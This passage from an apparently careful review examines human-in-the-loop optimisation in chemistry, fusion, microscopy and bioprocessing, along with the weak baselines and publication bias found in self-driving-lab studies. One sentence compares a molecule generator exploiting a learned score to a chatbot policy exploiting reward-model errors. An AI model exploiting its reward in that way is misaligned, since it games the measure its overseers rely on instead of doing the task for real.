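Experts can also train a model that later stands in for them. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), Choung, Vianello and colleagues did this with 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. The chemists saw two molecules at a time and chose which one they would follow up in an early search for a drug, giving more than 5,000 answers over several months.

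Two preliminary rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, measured how consistent the answers were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between chemists was 0.40 in one round and 0.32 in the other. Chemists agreed more with their own earlier answers, at 0.60 and 0.59. After the first round, chemists complained about pairs in which both molecules had obvious faults, so the researchers removed such molecules.

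In the main study, the researchers gave each pair to only one chemist and treated all 35 chemists as a single rater. This let them cover many more molecules, but they cannot tell from the data whether an unexpected answer was a mistake or a difference of opinion.

The researchers fitted a neural network to the comparisons, using the logistic rule of the Bradley–Terry model. They scored its predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from about 0.60 with 1,000 answers to more than 0.74 with 5,000, and was still improving. On the pairs from the preliminary rounds, it levelled off at about 0.75.

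The learned score's correlation with each of the common molecular properties stayed below about 0.4, so it did not just reproduce a standard formula. The closest match was QED, a measure of how much a molecule resembles known drugs. The score favoured ring systems that are common in medicines and penalised long flexible chains and reactive groups. It also flagged some molecules that had passed Novartis's own filters but that the researchers, judging by eye, considered unattractive.

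In one test, the score separated approved drugs from computer-generated molecules much better than QED did, but the drugs were much larger. When the researchers compared only smaller molecules, QED also separated the groups well, so part of the score's advantage may have come from size.

The researchers also used the score to guide a program that designs molecules. They found it useful to stop when scores approached the limits of the range seen on real data. Beyond that point, the program generated odd or invalid structures that wrongly received excellent scores. A chatbot's policy can exploit errors in a reward model in the same way.

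This study shows that a model can learn and reuse some of what chemists prefer. It does not test complementarity, because nobody made the preferred molecules and checked whether they worked better. The question was also deliberately vague, so the chemists' answers may mix knowledge with taste. Choung and colleagues report that Novartis projects already use the score to filter long lists of candidates. A useful next test would be to make some molecules chosen with the score and some without it, and have the laboratory measure both groups without knowing which is which.

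### Chemists steering a molecule generator

Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*, included a chemist in the process of designing molecules to act on DRD2, a dopamine receptor in the brain. They used REINVENT, a program that writes molecules as strings of text and learns to write ones with higher scores.

Most of the experiments used simulated chemists, but one medicinal chemist, a co-author of the paper, also took part. The system started with scores for ten random molecules. It then showed the chemist 100 more in batches of ten, and the chemist rated how likely each was to be active. A Gaussian process learned from the ratings and provided the score that REINVENT tried to raise.

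A separate model, trained on a large set of laboratory data, was used to score the results. Averaged over three runs, the predicted activity of the generated molecules rose from 0.18 to 0.52, with a standard error of 0.15 on the final figure. The best run went from 0.33 to 0.85. One run did not improve, which the researchers attribute to poor initial data. The chemist said the molecules in the best run were also easier to judge because more of them were active.

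The study compared the system before and after the chemist's answers, and it shows that a chemist can pass on useful knowledge in 100 ratings. But it did not test the chemist designing molecules alone, or the generator with another source of information of similar cost. With only three runs, the size of the gain is also very uncertain.

*Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (Nahal, Menke and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with a control group. It addressed a common failure in which the generator finds molecules that a property predictor wrongly rates as excellent. The study's predictor of DRD2 activity had learned from only 240 molecules, so it was unreliable for many of the molecules the generator could produce.

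The learner asked about molecules whose labels should most reduce its uncertainty about the top-ranked candidates. Chemists used a slider to show how far they agreed that a molecule was active, and the predictor gave confident answers more weight. Three real chemists, all co-authors, each judged about 150 molecules. The table shows the average results for the 500 highest-scoring molecules, with a separate reference model standing in for laboratory tests:

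| | No feedback | Chemist 1 | Chemist 2 | Chemist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity according to the predictor | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Activity according to the reference model | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Average error of the predictor | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The predictor became more accurate with all three chemists, but only chemist 3 clearly improved the molecules. With the other two, the error fell mostly because the predictor became less optimistic. That is still useful, since it could stop a laboratory from making molecules based on inflated predictions.

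The wording of the question seems to be part of the reason. The researchers asked chemists 1 and 2 how much they would "prioritize" a molecule as a DRD2 binder. Chemist 1 took this to mean how much they liked the molecule as a starting point for a drug, and favoured molecules that were stable and easy to make. Chemist 2 also misunderstood the aim. The learner treated both chemists' preferences as evidence of whether a molecule binds to DRD2, which is a measurable fact. The researchers then reworded the question for chemist 3 to ask about agreement with the prediction.

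Chemist 3 also had more experience in medicinal chemistry, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of expertise. Separating them would require randomly assigning the two wordings among chemists with similar backgrounds. One success in three is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

The control group makes this a better test than the earlier one, but it still did not include a chemist working alone. Simpler algorithms may also achieve some of the same gains. In simulations with a different molecular property, Nahal and colleagues found that keeping the generator close to known molecules reduced the predictor's error more than any other baseline they tried, but it also severely limited the kinds of molecule the generator could explore. On DRD2, simulated expert feedback beat this and the other alternatives.

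### Fusion, microscopy and cell culture

In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a pellet of fuel until its atomic nuclei fuse. Researchers typically get at most ten shots a day, on only a few days a year. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* describes a search for the best laser pulse, which has five adjustable parameters. Two physicists made 100 comparisons in about an hour, choosing from regions that experts considered promising. In each round of the search, two experts chose between two proposed shots.

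The method found the best pulse in four shots, compared with nine for the competing methods. The paper reports this as a 44% improvement, although going from nine shots to four is a 56% reduction. One competing method used the same type of pre-trained model without human advice, so the study compares the combination with an algorithm alone, but not with physicists choosing shots by themselves.

The shots were simulated, and the learner had trained on data from other versions of the same simulator. The researchers altered the physics between versions to imitate the gap between simulation and reality. If the result carried over to a real facility, an hour of two physicists' time would save half a day of shots. But it is unknown whether the real gap is similar, and the result comes from only five runs. The paper's other tasks, including ones on molecules and superconductors, used simulated raters.

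In microscopy, a scientist may recognise a good measurement without being able to write a formula for it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026) studied thin films of lead titanate, a material whose electrical polarisation can be switched. A person compared each new measurement with earlier ones, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these comparisons into scores that the search used.

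To reduce the work, the system also trained a stand-in voter, which matched each new measurement to the most similar earlier one and voted as that one's score would predict. A person checked the votes after every 15 or 30 comparisons and corrected between 16% and 25% of them on average, most often early on and when the search reached an unfamiliar pattern.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that the stand-in cut human voting by at least 75%. However, the person still had to look at every vote to find the wrong ones, so the time saved was probably smaller. The study used simulated images and stored measurements instead of a live microscope.

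The scientists wanted spectra with a large loop and little noise. The researchers compared the system's choice with the location that had the largest loop according to a formula, and judged by eye that the system's choice was less noisy. But the formula ignored noise, so this was a weak test. An algorithm using a formula that penalised noise might have done just as well. The case for human votes is stronger when scientists don't know in advance what they are looking for.

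In biotechnology, *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an expert choose experiments from a display of trade-offs. The researchers tested it on a simulation, with eight adjustable variables, of a culture of Chinese hamster ovary cells, which companies use to produce antibody drugs. The basic version shows every candidate that no other candidate beats on both predicted output and uncertainty. The expert can then set minimum requirements and pick experiments from what remains. The researchers also added two further criteria, the chance of meeting quality limits and how well a recipe would withstand small errors in execution.

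The method beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation (BO) when the expert had perfect knowledge of the process. Real experts make mistakes, so this result is an upper limit on how much their advice could help. Stricker and colleagues say their method is "not designed to outperform BO". They want experts to be able to apply requirements that are hard to write into a formula, such as whether a recipe is practical or would satisfy a regulator. A fair test of that aim would measure both the predicted output and how many of the recommended recipes a manufacturer could use.

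### Language models in the expert's place

In some methods, such as HapBO, a language model can give the advice instead of a human expert. The same standard for complementarity then applies to the language model. To find out whether it can replace a chemist, researchers also need to test a chemist advising the same optimiser.

A fair contest between chemists and language models is hard to run with the existing data. Shields and colleagues put their reaction yields online, and Choung and colleagues released their chemists' answers, so a language model may have been trained on either set. A good result could then reflect memory instead of chemical judgement. The chemists in the reaction game also had to play without reference books, whereas a language model has been trained on much of the published literature. Using unpublished reactions and giving both sides equal access to references would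 remove these problems.

A language model could answer 5,000 comparisons without tiring or taking up months of chemists' time. But its answers would all share that model's mistakes, so they would not be equivalent to answers from 35 chemists.

### Weak opponents and unpublished failures

Most tests of automated laboratories do not involve people. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, and only about 40% compared the system's performance with an alternative. The most common alternative was random sampling. The median speed-up was sixfold, meaning the system needed a sixth as many experiments to reach the same result.

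This figure is weak evidence of how much a laboratory would gain by replacing its experts. Of the 33 speed-ups that Adesiji and colleagues list, only two use people as the baseline. In one, people took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and an optimiser took ten. In the other, on battery electrolytes, even random search was 1.3 times as fast as the human researchers, and an optimiser was six times as fast as random search. Human performance evidently varies a lot between problems, so an average speed-up over random sampling can't replace a direct comparison with experts.

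Most of the tests also replay stored results, as the reaction game did. Replays are cheap, and researchers know the best answer in advance. But replays only allow experiments that somebody has already run, so they can't test a new ingredient, which might be an expert's most valuable suggestion.

Teams whose experts made no difference also have less reason to publish. Suppose 20 laboratories each test a form of expert advice that has no effect. On average, one will get a result significant at the 5% level by chance. If only that laboratory publishes, readers will see one success and no failures. The same selection can happen within a single study. If Sundin and colleagues had reported only their best run, readers would have seen predicted activity rise to 0.85 and would not have known that another run had not improved.
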